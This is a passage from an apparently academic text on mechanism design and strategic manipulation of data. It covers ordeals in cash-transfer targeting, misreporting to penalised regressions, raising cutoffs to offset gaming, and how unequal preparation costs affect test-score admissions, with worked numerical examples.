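With many applicants, the best rule is for the employer to shortlist everyone who claims a value above a certain bar, shortlist each of the others with 40 percent probability, and pick one person from the list at random. If applicants' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bar is about 0.61, which is also the average value of the person hired. Picking at random from all applicants would give 0.5. More applicants don't help beyond a certain point, even though the best of a thousand would almost certainly have a value above 0.99. Checking before the decision works much better, because a liar caught in time gets nothing.

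### Withholding a later recommendation

A planner who controls something else that people want can use it to reward honesty. Guo and Yan (2026), in *Coordinating Treatment Allocation and Recommendation*, give the example of a school that first allocates a limited number of places in small classes, which improve every student by the same amount. Students already know how good they are, but the school doesn't find out until later, when it decides which students to recommend to employers. Employers see only the recommendation, and they hire recommended students only if the group is good enough on average. The school wants as many students as possible to be hired.

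If the school makes these two decisions separately, it makes the first by lottery, because every student wants a place. Many places then go to students who will be too weak to recommend even after a small class, which doesn't help the school meet its goal.

The school can do better by asking students how good they are before it allocates the places. It announces that it will never recommend anyone who turns out to have misreported. This threat doesn't work on the weakest students, who wouldn't get a recommendation anyway. They will send whatever report gives them the best chance of a place, so the school can't give them a lower chance than anyone else. But it can persuade students just above them to report truthfully by offering a recommendation.

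Let a job be worth 1 to a student and a small class $u$, which is less than 1, and let $P$ be the highest chance of a place. The best rule has four groups, from the strongest students to the weakest:

| Students | Chance of a small class | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | $P$ | Always |
| Upper middle | $P$ | Only after a small class |
| Lower middle | $\frac{u}{1+u}P$ | Only after a small class |
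| Weakest | $P$ | Never |

Lower-middle students get fewer places, but a place also brings them a job. If they tell the truth, their expected payoff is

$$\frac{u}{1+u}P\,(u+1) = uP,$$

which is exactly what they would get by lying to have the higher chance of a place and then losing the recommendation. If a small class is worth half as much as a job, their chance of a place is a third of everyone else's. Suppose the school has places for 40 percent of its students and a fifth of them are in this group. The group's chance then falls from 40 to about 15 percent, and everyone else's rises to about 46 percent. Some of the extra places go to the weakest students and are wasted, but others go to strong students. This raises the average quality of the recommended group, so the school can recommend more people.

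Guo and Yan show that the school can offer students two tracks instead of asking them for a number. One has the normal chance of a small class, and the other has a lower chance but an easier standard for recommendation. Only the lower-middle students have any reason to consider the second track. Even they are indifferent between the two, so in practice the school would probably have to make the second slightly more attractive.

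The school always gains from combining the two decisions if it can't recommend everyone and recommending some students is feasible. But the argument assumes that the school learns each student's true quality perfectly and keeps its promises, including the promise not to recommend a good student who misreported. It also assumes that employers still trust the school's recommendations when weaker students are in the group. Researchers who evaluate such a programme shouldn't assume that the school assigned places at random just because it couldn't see who was good.

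### Making people go to some trouble

A planner can also make a free report costly, for example by requiring people to travel to an office and queue. Economists call such a requirement an *ordeal*, and call it *self-targeting* when people outside the target group choose not to apply because of it. An ordeal can work if the people the planner wants to reach find it easier than others do, or expect to gain more from applying.

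An afternoon in a queue costs a well-paid worker more in lost wages, but a poor family may feel a smaller loss more keenly, so it isn't obvious that poor people find queues easier.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2016) reports a 400-village experiment that tested an ordeal in an Indonesian cash-transfer programme. In some villages, households had to apply in person and then pass an asset test. In others, the government automatically enrolled households that passed the same test. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages where households had to apply. Making applications slightly more burdensome didn't improve targeting further.

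The researchers' model of the decision to apply suggests that the burden itself mattered less to the result than the test that followed. Most households weren't poor, and they didn't apply because they expected to fail the test.

Suppose the transfer is worth 100 to any family and applying costs 10. A poor family has a 60 percent chance of passing the test, so it expects to gain 60 and applies. A better-off family has a 5 percent chance, so it expects to gain 5 and does not apply. In a village with 20 poor families and 80 better-off ones, automatic screening would on average give transfers to 12 poor families and 4 better-off ones. With applications, the same 12 poor families get transfers and no better-off family does. Raising the cost of applying to 20 would put the poor families to more trouble without changing who gets transfers.

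In this example the ordeal works even though it burdens everyone equally and everyone values the money the same. But it works only with the test, because if everyone who applied got the transfer, the better-off families would apply too.

The usual objection to ordeals is that they are pure waste, because a fee gives the planner some money but nobody gets back the hours people spend in a queue. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a line of research that subtracts the wasted resources from the planner's payoff. It finds that waste can still help get a good to the right people, but that a planner may accept somewhat worse targeting to reduce the waste.

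Whether the waste is worth it depends on what the planner would do without the ordeal. Suppose that a subsidy costs 60 to provide and does 100 worth of good for a person in need but none for anyone else, and that a fifth of potential applicants are in need. If the planner can't tell them apart, giving everyone the subsidy loses 40 per person, so the best option is to have no programme. Now suppose that a queue costs each person in need 15 and keeps everyone else away. The programme then produces

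$$0.2 \times (100-60-15) = 5$$

per potential applicant. Perfect targeting without a queue would produce 8, so the queue wastes 3 of the 8, but the planner would otherwise get nothing. If the queue cost people in need more than 40, having no programme would be better. And if the planner could check each claim for less than 15, checking would beat the queue.

### When both sides want the right decision

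In the cases so far, people misreported because they wanted something the planner didn't want to give them. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in *The Model Selection Curse*, show that even a person who shares the planner's goal can have reason to misreport when the planner uses a common kind of statistical procedure.

The procedure is a *penalised regression*, which predicts an outcome from people's characteristics but adds a penalty for each characteristic it uses. The penalty keeps the model from fitting chance patterns too closely when there are many characteristics and little data. In a well-known version, the Lasso, the penalty grows with the size of the estimated effect, so the model drops characteristics that seem to matter little.

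The paper's example has one yes-or-no characteristic and two observations. To make it concrete, suppose that software chooses a drug dose and that the right dose is 10 for non-smokers and 11 for smokers. The software isn't given these doses. It has only a record of the dose that suited one earlier patient of each kind. Each record is 1 too low with probability 3/4 or 3 too high with probability 1/4, so the errors average zero.

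The software includes smoking in its model only if this reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 8, which happens when the two records differ by at least 4. If it leaves smoking out, it gives everyone the average of the two records. A new patient who smokes, and who needs a dose of 11, faces these possibilities:

| Smoker's record | Non-smoker's record | Probability | Dose if honest | Dose if lying |
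|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9/16 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 3/16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 14 | 13 | 1/16 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 14 | 9 | 3/16 | 14 | 9 |

The patient's answer matters only in the last row. There, a smoker who answers honestly gets a dose that is 3 too high, and one who claims not to smoke gets a dose that is 2 too low. A smoker who only wants a dose as close as possible to the right one should therefore claim not to smoke.

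The software uses the answer only when smoking appears to have a large effect, which in this example happens only when chance has exaggerated the effect. This resembles the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth. Patients can correct for the exaggeration by lying about smoking.

Few patients would work this out for themselves, but Eliaz and Spiegler point out that companies could sell advice on how to answer, much as they now sell advice on ranking higher in search engines. An internet user can also test such a lie by deleting cookies and seeing whether the recommendations improve.

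Honesty is the best policy again if any of these conditions holds:

- The records contain no errors.
- There is no penalty, so the software always uses the characteristic. This also requires equal numbers of records for smokers and non-smokers. With unequal numbers, a patient might lie to get an estimate that is biased but less erratic.
- Errors are symmetric, so that a record is as likely to be too high by a given amount as too low by it. The software may still exaggerate the effect of smoking, but never by enough to make lying worthwhile.

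More data don't necessarily solve the problem. If the penalty per record stays the same, a smoker in this example gains from lying in very large samples whenever the true effect of smoking is below 8/7, and here it is 1. The gain is tiny, though, because the software almost never includes smoking in samples that large. Statisticians usually reduce the penalty as the sample grows, but Eliaz and Spiegler leave open whether they do so quickly enough to make honesty optimal.

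Caner and Eliaz (2021), in *Should Humans Lie to Machines?*, study the same question for the Lasso with many characteristics. They give conditions under which, in large samples, people have no reason to lie to it. Their main practical advice is to keep the penalty above a certain threshold.

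## Manipulation when everyone faces the same cost

When changing the data is costly, people will only change it so far. If that limit is the same for everyone, the planner can raise the cutoff for treatment so that manipulation doesn't change who gets treated.

Braverman and Garg (2020) give a simple example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. Natural scores run from 1 to 100, and a university, say, wants to admit everyone whose natural score is at least 50. Each extra point costs an applicant a third of what a place is worth. If the university sets the bar at 50, applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores to reach it. If it sets the bar at 52, an applicant at 49 would need three more points, which would cost as much as a place is worth, so the applicant has no reason to manipulate. Applicants at 50 and 51 still find it worthwhile to reach 52. The university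 then admits exactly the people it wants, but applicants at 50 and 51 bear a cost they would avoid if nobody could manipulate the score.

### How far to raise the cutoff

Bong works out the correction for treatment effects. Suppose a person's CATE depends on their natural covariates $x$ in a linear way,

$$\tau(x) = \beta \cdot x + \delta,$$

where $\beta$ lists how much each covariate adds to the effect. An agency announces a cutoff $k$ and treats everyone whose shown covariates $x'$ give a score $\tau(x')$ of at least $k$. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ costs $\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert^2/2$, so the cost rises with the square of the distance. The cost parameter $\lambda$ is the same for everyone, and the treatment is worth 1 to everyone. Three steps give the most that anyone will raise their score:

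1. Nobody will pay more than 1, so nobody will move further than the distance $d$ at which $\lambda d^2/2 = 1$. That distance is $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$.
2. The cheapest way to raise the score is to move in the direction of $\beta$, where each unit of distance adds $\lVert\beta\rVert$, the length of $\beta$.
3. The most anyone will add to their score is therefore

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\,\lVert\beta\rVert.$$

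Bong calls $\rho$ the manipulation buffer. With one covariate that adds 1 to the effect per unit, and $\lambda = 8$, it is 0.5.

If the agency announces a cutoff of $k$, everyone whose true effect is at least $k-\rho$ gets treated. If it announces $k=\rho$, it treats everyone with a positive effect and nobody with a negative one, just as it would if manipulation were impossible.

This works because manipulation preserves people's order. Everyone can add the same amount to their score for the same money, so a person who starts ahead always needs a smaller, cheaper increase to reach the cutoff. Manipulation does make the data less informative. With a cutoff of 0.5, everyone whose natural score is between 0 and 0.5 shows exactly 0.5, so the agency can't tell them apart. But it doesn't need to, because the treatment helps all of them.

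Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) show in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that with a single covariate, a perfect cutoff exists for any shared cost that increases with the size of the move, not just a squared one. The planner finds the person who just barely deserves a positive decision and sets the cutoff at the highest value that person would be willing to move to.

"The same cost" must mean the same cost relative to how much each person values the treatment. In Munro's model, behaviour depends only on the ratio of cost to value. In Bong's model, a person who valued the treatment twice as much as everyone else would have a buffer 41 percent wider, even with the same $\lambda$. When buffers differ between groups, no single cutoff corrects for all of them.

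### Who pays for the correction

Suppose treatment effects are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the buffer is 0.5. Perfect targeting produces an average gain of 0.25 per person in the population, and a cutoff of 0.5 achieves it. But people with effects between 0 and 0.5 have to pay to qualify. A person with effect $\tau$ pays $\left((0.5-\tau)/0.5\right)^2$, as a share of the private value of the treatment. Someone with an effect just above zero gives up almost everything the treatment is worth to them, while someone at 0.4 gives up only 4 percent. Averaged over the whole population, the cost is

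$$\int_0^{0.5}\left(\frac{0.5-\tau}{0.5}\right)^2\frac{1}{2}\,d\tau = \frac{1}{12},$$

or about 8 percent of the private value of the treatment.

Lower cutoffs cost people just as much in total, but the cost falls on different people:

| Announced cutoff | Average treatment gain | Cost to people with negative effects | Cost to people with positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.083 | 0 |
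| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.083 |

The full correction shifts the cost of manipulation from people the treatment would harm to people it would help. A cutoff of 0.25 removes three-quarters of the shortfall in treatment gains and puts only an eighth as much burden on people with positive effects as the full correction would, so a planner who cares about that burden may prefer this cutoff.

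In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this trade-off for institutions that want to classify people accurately. An institution that classifies more accurately than it would by ignoring manipulation must also make it more costly for people who deserve a positive decision to get one. They note that even creditworthy Americans routinely take artificial steps to raise their credit scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines.

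In the example with a buffer of 0.5, the cost of manipulation would offset a third of the 0.25 gain if a unit of private value counted as much as a unit of treatment effect. Averaged over everyone, this cost is $\rho/6$. Making manipulation less costly widens the buffer and so raises the total cost, at least up to a buffer of 1. Those who manipulate still spend a third of the treatment's value on average, but more people have to manipulate to qualify because the cutoff is higher.

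A planner who doesn't know the buffer and searches for the right cutoff by re-estimating effects can stop too early. At a cutoff of 0, the people who show exactly 0 have an average effect of −0.25, so the planner raises the cutoff slightly. Most of them follow it up, but those with the most negative effects drop out, and the planner raises it again. At 0.25, the people gathered at the cutoff have an average effect of zero, so the planner has no reason to raise it further. Re-estimation would also leave a cutoff of 0.5 unchanged, so both cutoffs are fixed-point rules, but only 0.5 gives the full gain.

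### Competing for a fixed number of places

A school with a fixed number of places can admit the applicants with the highest scores and let competition raise the cutoff, so it doesn't have to calculate a correction. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) study this case in *Strategic ranking*. In their model, an applicant's score is their skill multiplied by a factor that increases with effort, and effort costs everyone the same. The model is in equilibrium when no applicant can gain by changing their effort alone. In every equilibrium, applicants have the same chances of admission as if the school had ranked them by skill alone.

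The reason is similar to the one in Bong's model. A more skilled applicant needs less effort to reach any given score, so if a score is worth the effort to a less skilled applicant, it is also worth it to a more skilled one. The school can therefore pick the right people without knowing what effort costs.

Applicants may still bear a large cost. Liu and colleagues illustrate their model with skill spread evenly from zero upwards, a score equal to skill times the square root of effort, and a cost equal to effort squared. Suppose the school admits the top 20 percent. Everyone admitted has to reach a score that would cost the best rejected applicant the full value of a place, because that applicant would get in if the required score were any lower. The weakest successful applicants bear a cost of nearly the full value of a place and the strongest bears 41 percent of it, with an average of 65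 percent. Liu and colleagues assume that the school benefits from this effort because it prefers higher scores. If the effort goes into test-taking tricks, it has a cost but no such benefit. Applicants as a group would do best under a pure lottery, where nobody has to make any effort.

Order is harder to preserve when the score combines several skills. Suppose a school adds up the scores in two subjects, and each hour of work adds points in proportion to skill in that subject. An applicant with skills of 6 and 6 has a higher total than one with 9 and 1. But the second applicant can gain 9 points an hour by working on the stronger subject, while the first gains only 6, so the second ends up with the higher score. Liu and colleagues show that, with constant returns to effort, everyone works only on the subject where an hour adds most to their total. The final ranking then follows that one strength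 instead of the combination of skills the school wanted to reward.

In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager (2022) call it a "very strong" assumption that everyone is equally able to change their data. Their example is college admissions, where richer students can more easily pay for tutoring.

### When the bar can't go any higher

A planner can raise the cutoff only if higher values are possible. Braverman and Garg imagine someone who judges people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get easier to buy, the judge can require more of them, up to the number that fits in the study.

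The coupon shop has this problem from the start, because it sees only whether a cart has waited. Suppose waiting costs every always-buyer the same amount. If it costs 5 dollars or more, a coupon isn't worth the wait, so the shop can give one to every customer who waits and earn the full 6.875 dollars per customer. (At exactly 5 dollars, this assumes that always-buyers check out immediately when they gain nothing by waiting.) If waiting costs less than 5 dollars, a guaranteed coupon leads all the always-buyers to wait, and the shop has no stricter signal it can require.

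It can only make the coupon less likely. If waiting costs 2 dollars, a coupon with probability $p$ doesn't attract always-buyers as long as $5p \le 2$, so the highest safe probability is 0.4. Profit per customer is then

$$5 + 0.4 \times 1.875 = 5.75,$$

which is 40 percent of the possible gain from targeting. With any higher probability, all the always-buyers would wait and profit would drop below 5 dollars. The rule is falsification-proof, since nobody gains by showing anything but their natural covariate, but 60 percent of reluctant buyers go without a coupon.

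With more detailed data, the shop could set a stricter rule for coupons. Suppose it could see how long each cart had been left, each minute of waiting cost an always-buyer 50 cents, and reluctant buyers left their carts for hours anyway. The shop could then target perfectly by giving coupons only after ten minutes.

With Munro's waiting costs, which average 5 dollars but vary among always-buyers, guaranteeing a coupon to customers who wait earned the shop only 5.625 dollars per customer. If every always-buyer had a waiting cost of exactly 5 dollars, the same rule would earn 6.875 dollars per customer, so the 1.25 dollar difference comes entirely from the spread in costs.

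### When the planner has to estimate the cost or the effect

The correction also depends on knowing how far people will move. In the example with evenly spread effects, suppose the planner believes the buffer is 0.5 when it is 0.7. The announced cutoff of 0.5 then lets in people with effects down to −0.2, and the planner loses 0.01 of the 0.25 gain, or 4 percent. The loss is small because the mistake affects only people for whom treatment makes little difference. As long as the planner knows the effects, the loss per person can't exceed the error in the buffer.

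A small error in the assumed cost can reduce accuracy much more than it reduces treatment gains. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) consider a planner who wants to classify people correctly and can choose a rule only once. They prove that for any error in the assumed cost, however small, there is a population in which a rule that would be perfect under the assumed cost does no better than a coin toss under the true one. When the error is small, everyone the rule misclassifies must be close to the line. Each of these mistakes lowers accuracy as much as any other, but it has little effect on treatment gains if the person's treatment effect is close to zero.

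When the agency estimates the treatment effect, people respond to the score it announces, not to their true effect. If the agency overestimates every element of $\beta$ by 20 percent, people can raise their announced score by 20 percent more for the same money, so the correction also has to be 20 percent larger.

Bong tests the correction in simulations with five covariates and three groups that face different costs. The agency knows the costs but estimates the treatment effects from data on 6,000 people. When each group has its own corrected cutoff, so that everyone under a given cutoff faces the same cost, the average shortfall is only 0.001 out of a possible gain of about 0.298. With no correction, the agency loses 0.135 and treats 87 percent of people instead of 53 percent. The test is favourable because the true effects are linear, as the agency's estimator assumes.

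If the agency doesn't know the costs, it can estimate the buffer from people's responses to an existing rule. If an applicant who started 0.4 below the cutoff gets in and one who started 0.6 below doesn't, the buffer must be at least 0.4 and less than 0.6. In Bong's simulations, the midpoint between the two bounds is typically off by only about 0.003 if everyone behaves exactly as the model predicts. But if responses are noisy, or people value the treatment differently, some applicants who get in may have started further below the cutoff than others who don't, in which case no single buffer fits the data.

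A separate simulation estimates both the effects and the buffers, using 1,200 people's responses for the buffers:

| Correction | Total shortfall | From harmful treatment | From missed benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1278 | 0.1278 | 0 |
| Midpoint of the bounds | 0.0118 | 0.0036 | 0.0082 |
| Upper bound | 0.0159 | 0.0004 | 0.0155 |

Even with these estimates, the midpoint correction removes about 91 percent of the shortfall. The upper bound suits an agency that mainly wants to avoid harm, but some harm remains because the agency still mistakes some negative effects for positive ones. Much of the remaining shortfall may come from unequal costs rather than estimation error. In the first simulation, where the agency knew the costs, the best single cutoff for all three groups still lost 0.012.

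Some people may not respond to the rule, and a raised cutoff then excludes those who would benefit but don't make the effort to qualify. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) finds that the best threshold falls as the share of such people rises. In the example with evenly spread effects, if one person in five ignores the rule, the best cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the planner still gets 96 percent of the possible gain.

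## Unequal costs and the use of test scores

Raising the cutoff can undo manipulation when everyone can add the same amount to their score. If some people can add more than others, two applicants with the same final score may have had very different original scores, and the planner can't tell whose was higher.

### When one score reflects two traits

Suppose Ana's natural test score is 60 and Ben's is 50, but Ben can prepare at a third of the cost. Raising a score by $d$ points costs Ana $d^2/10$ and Ben $d^2/30$. Each of them prepares until one more point costs as much as it is worth, which gives these scores:

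| Value of one extra point | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 |

If preparation cost them both the same, Ana would stay 10 points ahead, and a planner who knew the cost could subtract the extra points. When the costs differ, a planner who sees two scores of 65 cannot tell that one should be reduced more than the other.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study this problem in general. Each person has a natural score $\eta$ and a gaming ability $\gamma$. An observer, such as a college or a lender, sees only the score $x$ that the person chooses to show, and estimates the natural score from it. In the leading example, a person chooses $x$ to maximise

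$$s\,\hat\eta(x) - \frac{(x-\eta)^2}{\gamma},$$

where $\hat\eta(x)$ is the observer's estimate and $s$ is the stakes, or how much a higher estimate is worth. Gaming ability can mean skill at manipulation, but it can also mean a stronger desire for the reward or fewer scruples about cheating. The observer knows how both traits vary in the population and draws the correct average conclusion from each score. The outcome is therefore a fixed point, since the observer doesn't commit to a rule in advance.

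In simpler models of signalling, people differ in only one trait. Someone with a higher natural score can then reach every high score at a lower cost, a property economists call *single crossing*. It allows an equilibrium in which people with different natural scores always show different scores. The observer can then infer each person's natural score from the one they show, although everyone may waste effort on exaggeration. With two traits, single crossing fails. A score of 62 costs Ana 0.4 and Ben 4.8, while a score of 80 costs Ana 40 and Ben 30, so neither has the lower cost at every score.

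The main result is that higher stakes make scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural scores. A linear version of the model, which Frankel and Kartik use in their work on manipulable data, shows how large the effect can be. A person with gaming ability $\gamma$ adds $m\beta\gamma$ points, where $\beta$ is the weight that the observer gives to the score and $m$ grows with the stakes. If the two traits are uncorrelated, the share of the variation in scores that comes from natural scores is

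$$\frac{1}{1+k^2\beta^2}, \qquad k = \frac{m\,\sigma_\gamma}{\sigma_\eta},$$

where $\sigma_\gamma$ and $\sigma_\eta$ are the standard deviations of gaming ability and natural scores. At the fixed point, this share equals $\beta$ itself, because that is the weight a regression would give. Solving for it gives:

| $k$ | Share of variation from natural scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 50% |
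| 10 | 20% |

Doubling the stakes from $k=1$ to $k=2$ lowers the share from 68 to 50 percent. The observer trusts the score less as the stakes rise, which weakens the incentive to game it but only partly offsets the loss. A planner who can commit may do better by giving the score even less weight. If everyone has the same gaming ability, $\sigma_\gamma$ is zero and so is $k$. The observer can then infer natural scores exactly from the test scores, however high the stakes are and however easy manipulation is.

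The problem is worse if people with low natural scores tend to be better at gaming the test. If the incentive is strong enough, a higher score then indicates a lower natural score, as with Ana and Ben when a point is worth 2.

Frankel and Kartik also find that when more observers start to use a score, it can become less informative for those who already used it, because people have more to gain by manipulating it. For example, if employers and landlords began to check credit scores, borrowers would have more reason to manipulate their scores, and lenders might learn less from those scores.

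### One cutoff for two groups

Bong works out how unequal manipulation costs affect a treatment rule, using an example with two groups. Members of one group will add at most 0.90 to their score, a limit called the manipulation buffer. The other group's buffer is 0.35 because the same change in score costs its members about 6.6 times as much.

Suppose that treatment effects in both groups are again spread evenly between −1 and 1, for a possible gain of 0.25 per person. As before, a cutoff of $k$ treats a group with buffer $\rho$ down to a true effect of $k-\rho$. The agency makes mistakes only about people whose effects lie between zero and that point, so the loss per member of the group is

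$$\int_0^{|k-\rho|} \frac{t}{2}\,dt = \frac{(k-\rho)^2}{4}.$$

The same formula applies whether the cutoff is too low for the group, so the treatment harms some members, or too high, so some members who would benefit don't receive it.

| Announced cutoff | Loss in low-cost group | Loss in high-cost group | Average loss, groups of equal size | Average loss, 80% in low-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
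| 0 | 0.2025 | 0.0306 | 0.1166 | 0.1681 |
| 0.625 | 0.0189 | 0.0189 | 0.0189 | 0.0189 |
| 0.79 | 0.0030 | 0.0484 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.0756 | 0.0378 | 0.0151 |

With a cutoff of 0, the agency treats 95 percent of the low-cost group, and the harm cancels 81 percent of that group's possible gain. To avoid all harm, the agency has to announce a cutoff of 0.90. Bong proves that the lowest safe cutoff always equals the largest buffer, so the people who can manipulate most easily determine it for everyone. At 0.90, members of the high-cost group with effects between 0 and 0.55 go without the treatment, and they are more than half of the people in that group whom it would help.

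In this example, an agency that wants the largest total gain should set the cutoff at the average buffer, weighted by group size. If the groups are equally large, this cutoff is 0.625, which also equalises their losses. If 80 percent of people are in the low-cost group, it rises to 0.79, and members of the high-cost group then lose 16 times as much on average as members of the low-cost group. An agency that wants to limit the loss in the worse-off group would stay at 0.625. Compared with a cutoff of 0.79, this reduces the high-cost group's loss by about 60 percent but raises the average loss across both groups by more than half.

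These simple answers depend on effects being evenly spread. In general, the cutoff that maximizes total gain also depends on how many people in each group have effects near the point where treatment stops. A badly placed cutoff does little damage in a group with few people near that point.

The three groups in Bong's simulation show the same conflict. They make up 60, 25 and 15 percent of the population, with buffers of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35, and their treatment effects follow a bell curve:

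| Aim | Cutoff | Loss from harm | Loss from missed benefits | Loss in worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 0.773 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| No harm | 0.901 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| Smallest loss in worst-off group | 0.625 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |

The last of these cutoffs protects the worst-off group largely by admitting people in other groups whom the treatment harms. Whether a group's "loss" matters to its members depends on who bears the treatment effect. If a credit-building programme leaves some borrowers worse off, those borrowers bear the harm. In the coupon problem, the shop bears it, and the always-buyers in the group with the largest loss would benefit from the discount.

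### A separate cutoff for each group

If the agency could announce a cutoff of 0.90 to one group and 0.35 to the other, neither group would lose anything. In Bong's simulation, separate cutoffs nearly eliminate the average loss and reduce the worst-off group's loss to 0.003. For several reasons, an agency may be unable or unwilling to use separate cutoffs.

Most obviously, a rule that holds people to different standards according to race, for example, may be illegal even if it corrects for a real difference in costs. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023) suggest that a ban on using race in admissions may also lead more colleges to stop requiring tests. In related work, they show that, under broad conditions, a college can't gain by making tests optional if it can use scores however it likes and can commit to how it will use them, even when some students can prepare more easily than others. Unequal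 preparation is therefore a reason for such a college to interpret scores differently, but isn't by itself a reason to do without them.

Separate cutoffs also require a group label that people can't fake, which Bong assumes. If a school set a lower cutoff for children from poor neighbourhoods, some families who now give false addresses near a good school would have a reason to give false addresses in poor neighbourhoods instead.

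Even if nobody manipulates the label, it is only a rough guide to costs, since some people in a poor neighbourhood can afford a tutor. Suppose half the population has each buffer and the label is right for 80 percent of people in each group. The best cutoffs are then 0.79 for people with the low-cost label and 0.46 for the others. Using the imperfect label lowers the average loss by about a third, from 0.0189 to 0.0121. But people with high costs and the wrong label now face a cutoff of 0.79 instead of 0.625, and their average loss rises to 0.0484.

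### Competing when some people can prepare more cheaply

When everyone faces the same costs, competition for a fixed number of places selects the same people as a ranking by natural scores, but when costs are unequal it doesn't. Suppose natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a college has places for 20 percent of applicants. Half of the applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 20 points to get in, and the other half by only up to 5. Competition raises the cutoff from 80 to 92.5, the score that exactly 20 percent of applicants are willing to reach. The college then admits everyone in the first group with a natural score of at least 72.5, but nobody in the second group below 87.5. The first group gets 69 percent of the places. The average natural score of admitted students falls from 90 to about 88.6, even though the cutoff is higher.

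Sahoo and Wager study competition of this kind over time. Their college uses a fixed selection criterion, which is a weighted sum of test scores and grades. Each year goes like this:

1. Applicants learn the weights and last year's admission threshold.
2. Each applicant decides how much to raise their test scores and grades, weighing the cost against the better chance of a place.
3. Luck adds or removes some points, because nobody fully controls how they do in an exam.
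4. The college admits the highest scorers until it is full, which sets this year's threshold.

The next year's applicants respond to the new threshold, so it may move again. The system is in equilibrium when applicants' responses to a threshold lead to the same threshold.

If luck doesn't affect test scores, an applicant aims exactly at last year's threshold as long as reaching it is worth the effort. If the threshold rises even slightly above the highest score worth reaching, the applicant gives up and goes back to their natural score. These sudden jumps can prevent the threshold from settling. Luck makes applicants less sure of the result, so they change their effort gradually, which helps the threshold settle.

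Sahoo and Wager prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if the variance $\sigma^2$ of the luck satisfies

$$\sigma^2 > \frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi e}},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly the cost of an extra point rises, for the applicants for whom it rises most slowly. If the variance is more than twice this bound, the threshold also converges to the equilibrium from any starting point. To see how much luck this requires, suppose there is a single score and the cost rises with the square of the increase. If the applicants with the lowest costs would add as much as 100 points to be certain of a place, luck must have a standard deviation of about 35 points for the first result and 49 for the second. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the threshold may settle with less luck.

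The proof also requires costs that rise at least as fast as the square of the change, a finite number of applicant types, and a scale long enough that nobody's best choice is at the top or bottom. The result is exact only for an infinitely large pool of applicants. In a real pool, the threshold keeps moving around the equilibrium, but it moves less when there are more applicants.

A college that changes its criterion should therefore judge the new one at its equilibrium. In the first year, applicants respond to a threshold left over from the old criterion. As the threshold moves, some applicants give up and others start to prepare, so the college may admit different students. Testing the new weights on a few applicants wouldn't reveal this, because they are too few to move the threshold. A rising threshold doesn't prove that the criterion works. Sahoo and Wager cite evidence that the 75th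 percentile of maths SAT scores among accepted students rose steadily at leading American colleges between 1986 and 2003. As the example with the 92.5 cutoff shows, this can happen even while the college admits students with lower natural scores.

### A simulation with real students

Sahoo and Wager test their approach with data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, which followed American eighth graders through school and beyond. They use records of 14,915 students, with four test scores, five average grades, socioeconomic status and later enrolment. The survey doesn't show what students' marks would have been without preparation, so the researchers assume a cost for changing each mark and infer the unprepared marks from the recorded ones. In their simulation, test scores are easy to raise, and equally easy for everyone, while grades are hard to raise, especially for poorer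 students. To save computing time, they reduce the population to eight representative types.

The simulated college can admit 30 percent of applicants. It pursues one of three goals and chooses its weights in one of three ways. The first ignores manipulation and uses an ordinary randomised experiment to find the students with the largest treatment effects. The second foresees how students will respond but ignores the effect on the threshold. The third takes both into account, using a series of small experiments to improve the weights. These are the average results per applicant at equilibrium, over ten runs with a million simulated students at each step:

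| Goal | Ignores manipulation | Foresees manipulation only | Foresees manipulation and the moving threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months enrolled after high school | 4.02 | 5.10 | 5.95 |
| Natural test scores | 2.68 | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| Places for poorer students | 1.63 | 1.71 | 2.71 |

Rejected applicants count as zero, so the first row corresponds to about 13, 17 and 20 months per admitted student. Accounting for the threshold raises the result by 17 percent for the first goal and 58 percent for the third, compared with foreseeing manipulation alone. For the second goal, all three methods do about equally well.

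The best weights can benefit students who are able to game the system. When the goal is months of enrolment, they favour the grades that richer students can raise more easily, because richer students in the survey also stayed enrolled longer. When the goal is to admit poorer students, the best weights on grades are negative. No real college would reward bad grades, and doing so would give students a reason to get them, so this result is more useful as a demonstration of the method's power than as a guide to admissions policy.

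In the simulation, ignoring the threshold can cause significant losses, but we can't infer their size at a real college because the researchers chose the manipulation costs. The assumption that everyone can raise test scores equally easily is doubtful. *Shadow Education, American Style*, by Buchmann, Condron and Roscigno, used the same survey and found notable class differences in SAT preparation, particularly in expensive courses and private tutoring.

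### Who prepares, and how much it helps

More recent data also show unequal preparation. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025) analyses a national survey of the American high school class of 2013. By the spring of their third year, 69 percent of students in the top fifth by socioeconomic status had taken a preparation course, an admissions test or both, compared with fewer than half in each of the three lowest fifths. Prices help explain the difference. Commercial online courses cost between 159 and 397 dollars, and one large company charges 175 to 364 dollars an hour for private SAT tutoring.

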